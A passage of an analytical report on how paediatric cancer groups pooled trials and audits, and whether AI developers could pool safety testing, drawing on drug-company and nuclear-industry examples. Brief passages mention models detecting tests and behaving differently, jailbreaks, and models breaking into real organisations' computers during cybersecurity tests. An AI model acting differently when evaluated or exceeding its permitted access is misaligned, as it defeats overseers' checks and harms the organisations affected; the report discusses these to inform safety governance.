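The NCI had required on-site monitoring since 1982, eight years before anyone noticed the problem in Montreal, so requiring audits was clearly not enough. The institute proposed stricter fraud-reporting rules in April 1994, and its director, Samuel Broder, said the case had led to major changes in monitoring and auditing, The Cancer Letter reported.

Under the rules in force since August 2025, a group that reasonably suspects deliberate falsification must tell the NCI immediately by telephone and email, even without proof. If that rule had applied in 1990, the NSABP would have had to tell the NCI after the September audit at the latest.

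Groups audit new main members within 18 months of enrolling their first patient, and every hospital at least once every three years. SWOG, a group that runs trials in adults, has the same timetable (Gonzales, 2026, *Quality Assurance Program*). Auditors normally check at least 10 per cent of the patients enrolled since the last visit, rounded up, so they check at least two if a hospital has enrolled 12. They compare the data sent to the group with the original medical records and inspect consent forms, ethics approvals and the pharmacy's drug records.

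Auditors tell the hospital four to six weeks in advance which cases they will review, which gives staff time to find the records but also time to alter them. If the hospital has enough patients, auditors therefore also pick at least one case that they reveal only the day before the audit or on the day itself. They may check only consent and eligibility in that case, and they skip the unannounced case when they work remotely.

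A 10 per cent sample is much better at catching widespread fraud than occasional fraud. Suppose a hospital has enrolled 100 patients and auditors check ten records at random. If 20 of the 100 records are false, the auditors have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one. If five are false, the chance is only 42 per cent, and the auditors still have to recognise the record as false. According to the NCI's guidelines, deliberate fraud can be very hard to detect.

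The auditors come from the group, but they must have no conflict of interest with the hospital they visit, and the NCI can send an observer. They rate a problem as critical if it endangers patients or the integrity of the data, major if it makes the data questionable, and lesser if it has no significant effect on the study. Serious concerns can lead to another audit, usually within a year. The NCI has procedures for putting a hospital on probation, suspending it or withdrawing it from the group. Even then, the hospital must keep following the patients it has already enrolled, since the study would otherwise lose data on their outcomes.

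### Money, credit and publication

A hospital that joins a study takes on extra work, mostly for the benefit of future patients elsewhere. The NCI pays American members for each patient they enrol, which covers part of the cost. The hospital that identified and enrolled the patient gets the credit, even if it belongs to a larger institution. Outside hospitals can join a particular trial with the NCI's approval, but they receive no NCI money and still need an acceptable audit plan.

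The British group had no permanent funding in 2003. It cost more than £1.25 million a year to run, and about three-quarters of that came from grants, mainly from the charity Cancer Research UK. The rest came from donations, company-sponsored trials and a levy on each hospital related to the research it did.

Payment per patient rewards a hospital for recruiting, and so does praise like Fisher's for Poisson. Both can tempt a doctor to enroll patients who don't meet the entry criteria, which is one reason auditors check eligibility even when they check little else.

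Publication creates a similar conflict between the hospital and the group. A surgeon with 20 patients in the trial might want to write about them at once, but early results from one hospital could mislead other doctors and influence who joins the trial. Groups therefore normally hold back the main results until the study is ready to report, then publish them together. A few people who led or analysed the study are listed as authors, and the group's name is included to show that many others contributed. The 2010 thioguanine paper, for example, is labelled a report of the Children's Oncology Group.

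Other researchers can then check some of the work, because the NCI keeps an archive of patient-level data from published trials. One of these is AALL0631, a Children's Oncology Group leukaemia study, whose file gives each patient a code and lists treatments and side effects. The NCTN Data Archive's *NCT00557193 D2 Data Dictionary* warns that outsiders may not be able to reproduce the published figures exactly, partly because the archive sometimes has to alter data to protect patients' identities.

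## How much of the rise in childhood cancer survival is due to pooling?

O'Leary and colleagues credit the groups' trials with the rise in childhood cancer survival from about 10 to almost 80 per cent, but the evidence supports giving them only part of the credit. The groups were very good at finding out which of several treatments worked best, and doctors then quickly adopted it. But some of the most important treatments came from elsewhere, and general hospital care improved over the same fifty years. There is also no country to compare against that had all the modern drugs but never pooled its patients.

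Much of the groups' evidence compares later patients with earlier ones. *Progress Against Childhood-Cancer* (Vietti, Land and colleagues, 1992) reviewed every disease in which the Pediatric Oncology Group had run a series of trials under constant entry rules. It covered more than 7,000 patients, diagnosed between 1976 and 1989, in ten disease areas: four kinds of acute leukaemia, four of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a bone cancer, and advanced neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. Results improved significantly in eight of the ten. The entry rules had to stay constant because admitting healthier children to later trials would have raised survival even if treatment hadn't improved. But the comparison still can't separate the effect of the group's trials from the effects of other improvements between 1976 and 1989.

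*Improved survival for children and adolescents with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Hunger, Lu and colleagues, 2012) makes a similar comparison for the most common childhood cancer. It covers 21,626 patients who entered trials between 1990 and 2005, more than half of American cases in that period. Five-year survival rose from 83.7 per cent in the early 1990s to 90.4 per cent after 2000, so the share of patients who died within five years fell by about two-fifths. Survival improved in nearly every subgroup. The exception was babies up to a year old, among whom fewer died of the leukaemia but more died of the treatment.

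Hunger said in ecancer's *Largest ever study of childhood ALL shows improving survival* (2012) that the gain came from better use of existing drugs rather than from new ones. If he is right, this is good evidence that the cooperative groups contributed, because small changes in how drugs are used are hard to judge without a large trial.

### A trial that stopped early

Random assignment avoids the problem of comparing one decade with another. The Children's Oncology Group used it in its trial AALL1731 to test blinatumomab, a drug that brings the patient's own immune cells into contact with leukaemia cells. When the results came out, the French specialist André Baruchel explained that cure rates for this kind of leukaemia had stayed at around 90 per cent for nearly two decades. Phillips's *Blinatumomab Boosts Chemotherapy as Initial Treatment for Some Kids with ALL* reports Baruchel's view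 that doctors had achieved that rate with old drugs, most of them available since the mid-1970s, and that adding more of them or raising the doses no longer helped.

The trial randomly assigned 1,440 children to chemotherapy alone or to chemotherapy plus two 28-day courses of blinatumomab. According to *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (2024), an estimated 96.0 per cent of the blinatumomab group were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 87.9 per cent of those given chemotherapy alone, a difference of about one child in twelve. The monitoring committee saw the difference at its first planned review of the results and recommended ending random assignment.

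The trial closed two years early. Children's Oncology Group's *Cause for B-CELLebration* describes how doctors in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand immediately began rewriting treatment plans, even for children outside the trial. A year later the gap had held, with four-year figures of 94.8 and 86.9 per cent, according to AJMC's *Blinatumomab Boosts Survival in Pediatric ALL, but Faces Delivery Hurdles* (2025).

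The drug did not, however, reduce relapses confined to the brain and spinal cord, and it led to more bloodstream and catheter infections among children at average risk of relapse. It is also awkward to give, because each course is a four-week continuous infusion. In a survey of 149 of the group's American hospitals, 62 per cent reported at least one major obstacle to treating children outside hospital, most often the lack of a home-care company.

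The group deserves credit for proving blinatumomab's benefit and for how quickly hospitals acted on the result, but it did not invent the drug. Amgen makes it and paid for part of the trial, and regulators had approved it for relapsed leukaemia almost a decade earlier. According to HMP Global Learning Network, European doctors have since assigned 709 high-risk children to blinatumomab or further intensive chemotherapy, and reported at a 2026 congress that blinatumomab improved survival with fewer side effects.

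### Memphis and West Berlin

The largest single advance in childhood leukaemia came from one hospital. Donald Pinkel, the first medical director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, thought that doctors were failing because they gave the available drugs one after another. He wanted to use them together and to keep going long after the leukaemia seemed to have gone. His plan, Total Therapy, had several steps:

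- Several drugs together brought the child into remission, and a further intensive course followed.
- Radiation to the head, and methotrexate injected into the spinal canal, attacked leukaemia cells in places that ordinary chemotherapy reached poorly.
- The child then took a combination of drugs for up to three years.

Pinkel's first four studies, between 1962 and 1967, produced only seven long remissions. The fifth began in 1967 or 1968 and had 35 patients. Smithsonian Magazine's *Childhood Leukemia Was Practically Untreatable Until Dr. Don Pinkel and St. Jude* reports that 32 of them went into remission and that about half were still in remission three years later.

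The study hardly needed a control group, which it did not have, because the effect was so large. If the true rate of lasting remission had been 10 per cent, the chance of seeing 17 or more lasting remissions in 35 patients would have been far below one in a million. Detecting such a large effect did not require pooling patients. The cooperative groups had a similar case themselves. O'Leary and colleagues note that a Pediatric Oncology Group study of only 36 patients established chemotherapy after surgery as the standard treatment for a bone cancer.

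Many specialists did not believe Pinkel. Alvin Mauer, who ran the blood and cancer service at Cincinnati's children's hospital, wrote to him and accused him of deceiving people. Pinkel invited him to Memphis, where Mauer met the patients, read their charts and changed his mind. By 1973 most of the field had accepted the results, and other hospitals were repeating them. The treatment spread through published papers and visits to Memphis, and did not need a common protocol to do so.

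The groups were working on some of the same components as Pinkel. Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza (2024), in *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, credit Acute Leukemia Group B with showing that vincristine plus prednisone brought 84 per cent of patients into remission, and a south-western group with the first trial to show that continued drug treatment prolongs remission. Pinkel put the whole treatment together, but he had earlier work to build on.

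St. Jude went on designing its own studies and had reached 17 by 2017, according to *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022). *Integration of Next-Generation Sequencing to Treat Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia with Targetable Lesions* reports five-year survival of 94 per cent in the fifteenth. Hunger and colleagues found a slightly lower rate, 90.4 per cent, across the Children's Oncology Group, but their figure includes babies under one, who do badly and whom the St. Jude study left out. One rich hospital could evidently keep pace with a network of more than 200. But St. Jude is unusual in that children came to it from all over the country, so in a sense it pooled patients too.

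The next big step came from Germany. Pinkel had presented his results in Munich in 1968, and Creutzig reports in *Therapy Trials and Registry in the GPOH* that the first German cooperative trial nearly matched them six years later. In West Berlin, Hansjörg Riehm went further, giving eight drugs in the first eight weeks. In 1976 he founded the BFM study group with hospitals in Berlin, Frankfurt and Münster. Its first trial gave high-risk children a second intensive course after they had gone into remission, which American doctors call delayed intensification. The second course largely repeated the first, but replaced some drugs with closely related ones in case the surviving cells had become resistant.

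BFM's early evidence was a comparison with its own previous patients. The Children's Cancer Group then ran a trial called CCG-105 to test which parts of the German treatment mattered. Hayashi and colleagues report that delayed intensification, a later course of treatment, improved survival, but the German version of the second phase did no better than a milder American one. Children under ten who received the later course could also go without the drug daunorubicin at the start, and they spent fewer days in hospital.

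*Children's Cancer Group trials in childhood acute lymphoblastic leukemia* reports that ten-year event-free survival rose from 62 per cent in the 1983 to 1988 trials to 72 per cent in the next series, which ran to 1995. Delayed intensification was the most important part of the treatment for children at intermediate risk. The group then compared two courses of it with one. Two courses were better for intermediate-risk children in one trial, but later trials found no benefit from the second course in high-risk or standard-risk children.

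Delayed intensification therefore supports the case for pooling, but the American groups deserve only part of the credit. A German cooperative group introduced it, and an American one worked out which patients needed it.

The groups also reduced the harm that Total Therapy did, a benefit that survival figures don't measure. Radiation to the head saved lives, but it could damage children's thinking, and the Children's Cancer Group later found more brain tumours among patients who had received it in the group's early protocols. The group's trials showed that intermediate-risk children could safely have spinal injections of methotrexate instead if the rest of their chemotherapy was strong enough.

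### Better nursing, and the same rise in Britain

Intensive chemotherapy destroys healthy white blood cells along with the leukaemia, and many children used to die of infections during treatment. Smithsonian Magazine credits part of the later progress to better antibiotics and antifungal drugs. The American Society of Hematology's *Curing Pediatric Acute Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2008) also credits better control of bleeding and better nursing.

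Nobody can say exactly what share of the gain is due to this supportive care, because it multiplies the effect of the drugs. Suppose old drugs cure 40 per cent of the children who survive the treatment itself, new drugs cure 80 per cent, and better care cuts deaths from the treatment from 20 to 5 per cent. Overall survival rises from 32 to 76 per cent. If we count the new drugs first, they add 32 percentage points and better care adds 12. If we count better care first, it adds 6 points and the drugs add 38. Both calculations are correct, so a single percentage for "the contribution of trials" would be arbitrary even with perfect data.

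Survival also rose sharply among British children over the same years, though they did not belong to the American groups. *Trends in survival for childhood cancer in Britain diagnosed 1971-85* reports that five-year survival for acute lymphocytic leukaemia rose from 32 per cent among boys diagnosed in 1971–73 to 69 per cent among those diagnosed in 1983–85, and from 43 to 70 per cent among girls. *Survival from childhood cancer in northern England, 1968–2005* reports that five-year survival for the same disease, with both sexes combined, rose from 30 per cent in the first decade to 82 per cent in the last period.

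So the American groups were not essential. But the British figures do not show what would have happened if nobody had pooled patients, because British doctors had formed their own cooperative group in 1977 and could read what the Americans and Germans published.

Another comparison is between children and adults. Brennan, Federico and Dyer (2010), in *The war on cancer*, point out that the adult death rate from cancer had improved by less than 5 per cent since 1971, and that only 3 per cent of adult patients entered studies. They conclude that coordinated trials explain the progress in children "in part". That caution is justified, because childhood leukaemia responds to chemotherapy far better than most adult cancers do, and probably would have with fewer trials.

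High-risk neuroblastoma shows that a network also needs good treatments to test. The groups pooled these patients for decades too, and found that stem cell transplants and a drug related to vitamin A helped. Yet in 2008, O'Leary and colleagues still put survival for the most advanced stage of the disease below 50 per cent. Further progress had to wait for a better drug, an antibody treatment that the Children's Oncology Group tested in 226 children. The group reported in 2010 that event-free survival after two years was 66 per cent with the treatment, against 46 per cent with standard care.

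### Is a child better off inside a trial?

A trial can find a better treatment without helping the patients who take part. In AALL1731, half the patients received the treatment that turned out to be worse. Even so, many doctors believe patients do better in a trial than outside one, perhaps because a strict protocol and closer monitoring improve their care.

Jeffrey Peppercorn and colleagues examined the belief that cancer patients do better in trials in *The Lancet* in 2004. They found 26 published comparisons of patients inside and outside trials, and 14 gave some sign that the trial patients did better. But people who enter trials are often younger and fitter, and many patients are outside a trial because they were too ill to qualify. Only eight of the comparisons limited the outside group to patients who could have entered, and three of those eight favoured the trial patients. Studies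 of children and studies of patients treated before 1986 were overrepresented among the positive results. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to show a benefit from taking part.

Later studies had similar results. In 2010, Koschmann and colleagues found no advantage for children with newly diagnosed leukaemia who joined trials at a hospital in Seattle. In 2024, Iskander and colleagues published a larger review in *JAMA*. When they combined all the studies of cancer drug trials, participants had a 24 per cent lower risk of death, but in the high-quality studies alone, the difference shrank to 9 per cent and could easily have been due to chance.

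A child outside a trial often gets the treatment that the previous trial found to be best, from the same doctors in the same ward. If children inside and outside trials do equally well, one reason may be that the groups' results reach both, so equal outcomes don't necessarily count against the groups.

People often cite a 2008 comparison by Wendy Stock and colleagues as proof of the value of paediatric trials. It covered 321 patients aged 16 to 20 with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, who were in trials run by either the Children's Cancer Group or an adult group, Cancer and Leukemia Group B. About 90 per cent of patients in each group went into remission, but event-free survival at seven years was 63 per cent in the paediatric trials and 34 per cent in the adult ones.

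The patients were not randomly assigned, and those in the paediatric trials were younger on average. Within the adult group, 16- and 17-year-olds did much better than 18- to 20-year-olds. The paediatric protocols also gave earlier and stronger treatment to the brain and spinal fluid, and higher total doses of several drugs that do little damage to the bone marrow. Doctors who treat children may also have followed the schedule more strictly, and parents may have made sure that teenagers took their pills.

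Because both sets of patients were in cooperative groups, the study cannot show what pooling achieves. It shows only that two networks arrived at different treatments and that the children's doctors probably had the better one. Adult groups later tried a paediatric drug plan in patients up to 39, and 73 per cent were alive after three years, clearly better than adults had done before.

### Two standards for Wilms' tumour

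The American and European groups long disagreed about whether children with Wilms' tumour should have surgery or chemotherapy first, and each had a good reason.

A tumour that bursts during surgery can spill cancer cells into the abdomen. In an early European trial that Bhatnagar describes, tumours burst in 20 of 60 operations without earlier treatment, but in only 3 of 72 after radiotherapy. In a later trial, two drugs protected children about as well as radiation did. The Americans objected that the European trials did not require doctors to confirm the diagnosis before treatment, so a child with a harmless growth might receive unnecessary chemotherapy. The drugs could also erase evidence of how far the cancer had spread.

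Comparing the two approaches stage by stage can mislead, because the Europeans assigned stages only after chemotherapy. In an invented example, 89 of 100 children survive under either approach, and chemotherapy moves 20 of the 100 from stage III to a lower stage. These 20 had a better outlook than the other stage III children but a worse one than the children they join, so moving them lowers the survival rate in both groups even though the same number of children survive overall.

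| Stage | Surgery first: survivors | Chemotherapy first: survivors |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | 57 of 60 (95%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| III | 32 of 40 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All children | 89 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

Giving chemotherapy first looks worse at every stage, although exactly as many children survive overall. A stage-by-stage comparison would therefore lead to a false conclusion, even if the data were accurate.

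The two sides also defined spread to the lungs differently. The Europeans relied on chest X-rays, while the Americans also used CT scans, which can show smaller spots. Bhatnagar reports that 81 per cent of American children with distant spread were free of relapse after two years, and that European event-free survival was 83 per cent after four. The two figures come from differently chosen patients at different times after diagnosis.

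The split probably led to some repeated work. A European trial that opened in 1974 found that six months of chemotherapy after surgery worked as well as fifteen. The Americans later reached the same conclusion for advanced tumours in their fourth study, which used their own patients and staging system.

### Slow trials and low payments

Cooperation on this scale is slow. Brennan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a Children's Oncology Group trial took at least two years to open and another three to seven to complete. With analysis, a study could easily take a decade from first idea to answer.

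In the same year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published a critical report on the whole cooperative group system, for adults and children. The Institute found that trials took about two years on average to design, approve and open, and that only about 60 per cent were completed and published. The NCI also paid hospitals around $2,000 for each patient they enrolled, well below the hospitals' actual costs.

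The NCI responded by setting deadlines for opening trials, and it drops any trial that misses its deadline. In 2014 it replaced the old programme with the National Clinical Trials Network. Nine adult groups merged into four, while the Children's Oncology Group, which had formed through an earlier merger, stayed as it was. The NCI also raised payments to about $4,000 per patient for hospitals that enrolled many patients.

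The American groups still depend heavily on one funder, the NCI. For the 2026 budget year, the White House proposed cutting the NCI's budget from about $7.2 billion to about $4.5 billion. Congress refused, and in early 2026 it gave the institute slightly more than the year before. But the NCI had already decided in 2025 to stop funding the Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium, a smaller network that ran early trials of new treatments, when its grant ended in March 2026.

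## Do AI developers share the conditions that let hospitals cooperate?

NCI funding was one of several things that made cooperation easier for children's hospitals than it would be for AI companies. Each hospital also had too few patients to work alone and little profit to protect. Doctors built their careers by publishing, hospitals could all measure survival the same way, and the disease did not behave differently when studied. Frontier developers lack most of these advantages, and commercial rivalry is the biggest difference. But nuclear power companies and rival drug companies have pooled parts of their safety work.

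### What the hospitals had

No hospital had enough childhood cancer patients to do research alone. AI developers can buy all the test runs they want, but they can't buy real incidents, real attacks or access to a rival's model. The need for these is their only strong reason to pool safety testing.

The hospitals also gave up little by sharing their results. Many of the gains in leukaemia came from better schedules for old drugs, which no hospital could sell. Amgen stood to profit from blinatumomab, but the hospitals that tested it did not own it. A frontier developer, by contrast, sells the model that its safety staff examine. If it tells rivals that the model deleted a customer's records, their sales staff can use that against it. A full account of the failure might also reveal an unreleased product or show how a safeguard works.

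O'Leary and colleagues name the NCI as the Children's Oncology Group's principal funder. The NCI could insist on audits, independent monitoring boards and deadlines because a hospital that refused risked losing its funding and its place in the trials. Frontier developers get their money mainly from investors and customers, so no research agency can enforce similar demands on them. A government would have to pass a law or refuse to buy from companies that stayed out of a testing network.

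A testing network would also need a clear outcome to measure. Hospitals can all agree on whether a child is alive after five years, but AI safety has no outcome as clear as that. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed a policy proposal whose main requirements included evaluations for severe risks and outside audits. It found that these requirements depended on methods nobody had yet developed, including ways to measure loss of control over an AI system. Developers can count simpler things, such as how often a model gives out a dangerous recipe, but a model that rarely does so can still be unsafe in other ways.

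University doctors had a personal reason to take part because they need to publish, and the Children's Oncology Group produced more than 1,000 journal papers in its first eight years. AI safety researchers publish too, but their employers can decide what to release, and the testers' success rates that Kaur looked for are almost never published. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

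An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Leukaemia cells can become resistant to a drug, but enrolling a child in a trial does not itself change how the cells behave. People who attack AI models also read what developers publish and change their methods in response.

### Matching the parts

The table sets the parts of a cancer study beside their nearest AI counterparts.

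| Cancer research | Nearest AI counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One run or one use of a model | Partial. Developers can make more runs, and thousands of them may come from the same model |
| Diagnosis | An agreed label for the type of failure | Partial. A panel could review cases, but it has no tissue to put under a microscope |
| Treatment | A safeguard, such as extra training or a filter | Weak. Each developer applies its own safeguards to its own model |
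| Outcome | The rate of harmful behaviour in a test | No good match for survival |
| Toxicity report | Incident report | Good |
| Data centre (the group's records and statistics office) | A shared office for incident reports and test results | Good |

The weak match for treatment matters because hospitals in a shared study all give the same drug, while a safeguard that works on one developer's model may fail on another's. Developers could still run something like a trial if each tested its own model with and without the same safeguard and they compared the differences. But they would have only a handful of results, and whoever invented the safeguard would first have to explain it to the others.

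### Sixteen years for one answer

The Intergroup Rhabdomyosarcoma Study Group opened its first protocol in 1972, treated 686 patients and published its final report in 1988. A developer that replaces its main model every six months would go through more than 30 models during a study of that length, and ten during even a quick five-year trial.

Most of a childhood cancer trial is spent waiting for enough children to fall ill and then seeing whether they stay well. AI testers can finish thousands of runs in days, so their delays would come mainly from agreeing on a protocol and arranging access. The harder problem is that the results soon go out of date. A model's failure rate is of little use once the developer has withdrawn the model, but a finding about a test can last longer. If a test reliably catches models that researchers have trained to misbehave, it may also work on the next generation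 of models, although researchers would have to check that it does.

Developers would therefore do better to pool work on their tests than to run long joint studies of particular models. Drug companies made a similar choice in 2006.

### Drug companies and the rat kidney

In March 2006, five of America's largest drug companies agreed to share the laboratory methods they had developed for predicting whether a new drug would harm people. They shared them through the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which a non-profit, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), set up and ran. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advised the consortium but did not join it, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006).

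C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* explains why the companies needed each other. Several had newer safety tests, but their methods differed and no independent group had checked the tests. Regulators could not tell which to prefer, so they did not accept the new tests as proof of safety. A company that kept a better test to itself could use it to choose between its own drugs, but could not use it to persuade a regulator.

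Kidney damage was an early target. The standard blood tests measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that the kidneys remove, but neither test reliably reveals damage until the kidneys have lost a significant part of their function (Connor, Roberts and Tong, 2024, *Drug-induced kidney injury*). The same paper reports that kidney injury accounts for 8 per cent of drug failures before human trials and 9 per cent of failures during them, so every company stood to gain from an earlier warning.

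The consortium looked for markers, substances whose level in the urine rises when a drug injures the kidney. Its members pooled studies in rats, in which scientists could compare the urine with the damage in the tissue. They later did similar work on the pancreas, giving rats substances known to injure it and some of their own experimental drugs, and measuring whether the candidate markers responded.

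In May 2008, a little over two years after the launch, the FDA and its European counterpart accepted seven kidney markers for use in laboratory research, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Japan's regulator also accepted them. No single marker covers the whole kidney. According to *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children*, only one of the seven, kidney injury molecule-1, is specific to the proximal tubule, the part of the kidney that aminoglycoside antibiotics injure.

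Tests for people took much longer. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urine markers, meaning it accepted the panel for one stated purpose. Researchers may use it in the earliest human trials, with healthy volunteers, when they suspect a drug could harm the kidney tubules. They must also run the standard tests, and they may use the panel only to judge a group of volunteers on the same dose, not to monitor one person. By C-Path's count, members had shared more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten human studies to win this and the consortium's other approvals and letters of support.

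The consortium let its members keep some commercial advantage. They continued to compete over drugs. They could also patent testing methods that came out of the collaboration, provided they gave the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006).

It is less clear how much the new markers changed practice. Connor and colleagues still called creatinine and urea nitrogen the standard markers in 2024. A second industry group, HESI, won approval for its own kidney markers in 2010. It reports in *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* that those markers became routine in safety assessment across the industry, though it was describing its own success. Both accounts could be right if companies use the new markers in animal studies and most doctors still rely on the old blood tests.

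The closest equivalent for AI would be a joint programme to check safety evaluations. Developers could train some models to misbehave in known ways, as the drug companies gave rats known poisons, and see which evaluations detected the misbehaviour. They would not have to show each other their best products. But AI developers may lack a reward that the drug companies had. Once the FDA had qualified the human panel, any company could use it for the approved purpose without proving again that it worked.

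### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is the best outside account of how INPO works. The commission wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO.

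At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown.

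Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about some of his coal plants.

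Companies faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums to sites with good grades. It also required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight elsewhere. As of 2011, no company had ever left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, reinforced both pressures with its power to revoke a plant's licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, cites the argument that the threat of stricter regulation helps sustain the arrangement.

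The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that support. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs and INPO gained a reputation for power, but the leadership did not change until 1988, after the NRC had closed the plant.

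The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can spread a warning much faster than it can reform a company. In June 1989, a drainage fault and a maintenance error led to a shutdown at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. INPO had sent the industry a report by late September, while staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not identify the need for a notice until December. Still, if an AI model were in use for only six months, a warning that took three months would arrive halfway through that period.

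Nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Every US company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

### What the public cannot see

INPO's grades and inspection reports are secret. Members must not pass them on or use them in lawsuits or for competitive advantage, according to INPO's part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. When INPO shares a lesson from one plant with the others, it removes the plant's name. If it finds a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it makes sure the NRC knows.

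*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the arrangement. INPO told the auditors that publicity would make companies defensive and less candid, and that companies would aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. A federal court had ruled in 1990 that the NRC did not have to release INPO's event reports to the public.

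The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so the public missed roughly one in 16. Companies still had to file public reports of the events, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the same fault might affect other plants.

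INPO has also given the NRC a reason to inspect less. In 1982 the agency cut back one kind of special team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. An AI body that kept its findings secret, as INPO does, might make models safer, but it would do little about Brundage's complaint that outsiders cannot check what developers claim.

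### How much of the comparison survives?

The comparison with cancer research is open to a strong objection. The hospitals used public money to test shared treatments against an outcome that nobody disputed, while AI developers would expose the faults of their own products to competitors. The two industrial examples do not remove this difference. The drug companies shared tests but kept their drugs to themselves. The nuclear companies did show each other their failings, but they compete only in some areas and run a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites.

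The oil spill commission saw similar obstacles in the oil industry. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear power companies, and an official who regulated them warned that they might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential information. Oil companies also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Frontier AI resembles oil more than nuclear power in all these ways.

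Even so, the commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute on INPO's principles, adapted to their industry. It also pointed out that nuclear companies had not always been close. Before Three Mile Island, each had behaved like an "island unto itself", in the words of INPO historian Joseph Rees. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that writers who draw on nuclear safety are fairly optimistic about adapting its methods to AI, including its systems for reporting accidents and near misses.

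That optimism seems reasonable for incident reports, which resemble both the hospitals' toxicity reports and INPO's alerts. It is also reasonable for checking evaluations, where the drug companies are a better model than the hospitals. The comparison with hospitals is weakest for joint trials of safeguards, because developers have no common treatment and no outcome like survival.

Some of this work would cost less because there are so few frontier developers. If teams of INPO's size inspected five developers twice a year, for five and a half weeks each time, the work would occupy about 24 people full-time. But anonymity would be harder to protect. INPO can keep a plant anonymous by removing its name because there are dozens of plants, while with five developers, the other four could often guess which one had failed.

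A body for AI would probably need a government behind it, as INPO has the NRC behind it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on the regulator of US stockbrokers. Purely voluntary schemes have a poor record. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

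Nuclear companies joined INPO because they had just seen at Three Mile Island how one company's accident could threaten all of them. Newcomers are less sure that they need INPO. Of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. AI developers have not had a comparable accident, so they may be just as slow to cooperate.

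## How do AI developers share incidents, and what would a pooled registry need?

Between 21 July and 19 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. All four companies belong to a body that exists partly to pass on safety warnings. Yet as far as the public record shows, this warning spread through a blog post and a testing contractor they shared.

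### The Frontier Model Forum

The body is the Frontier Model Forum, launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse.
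- Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

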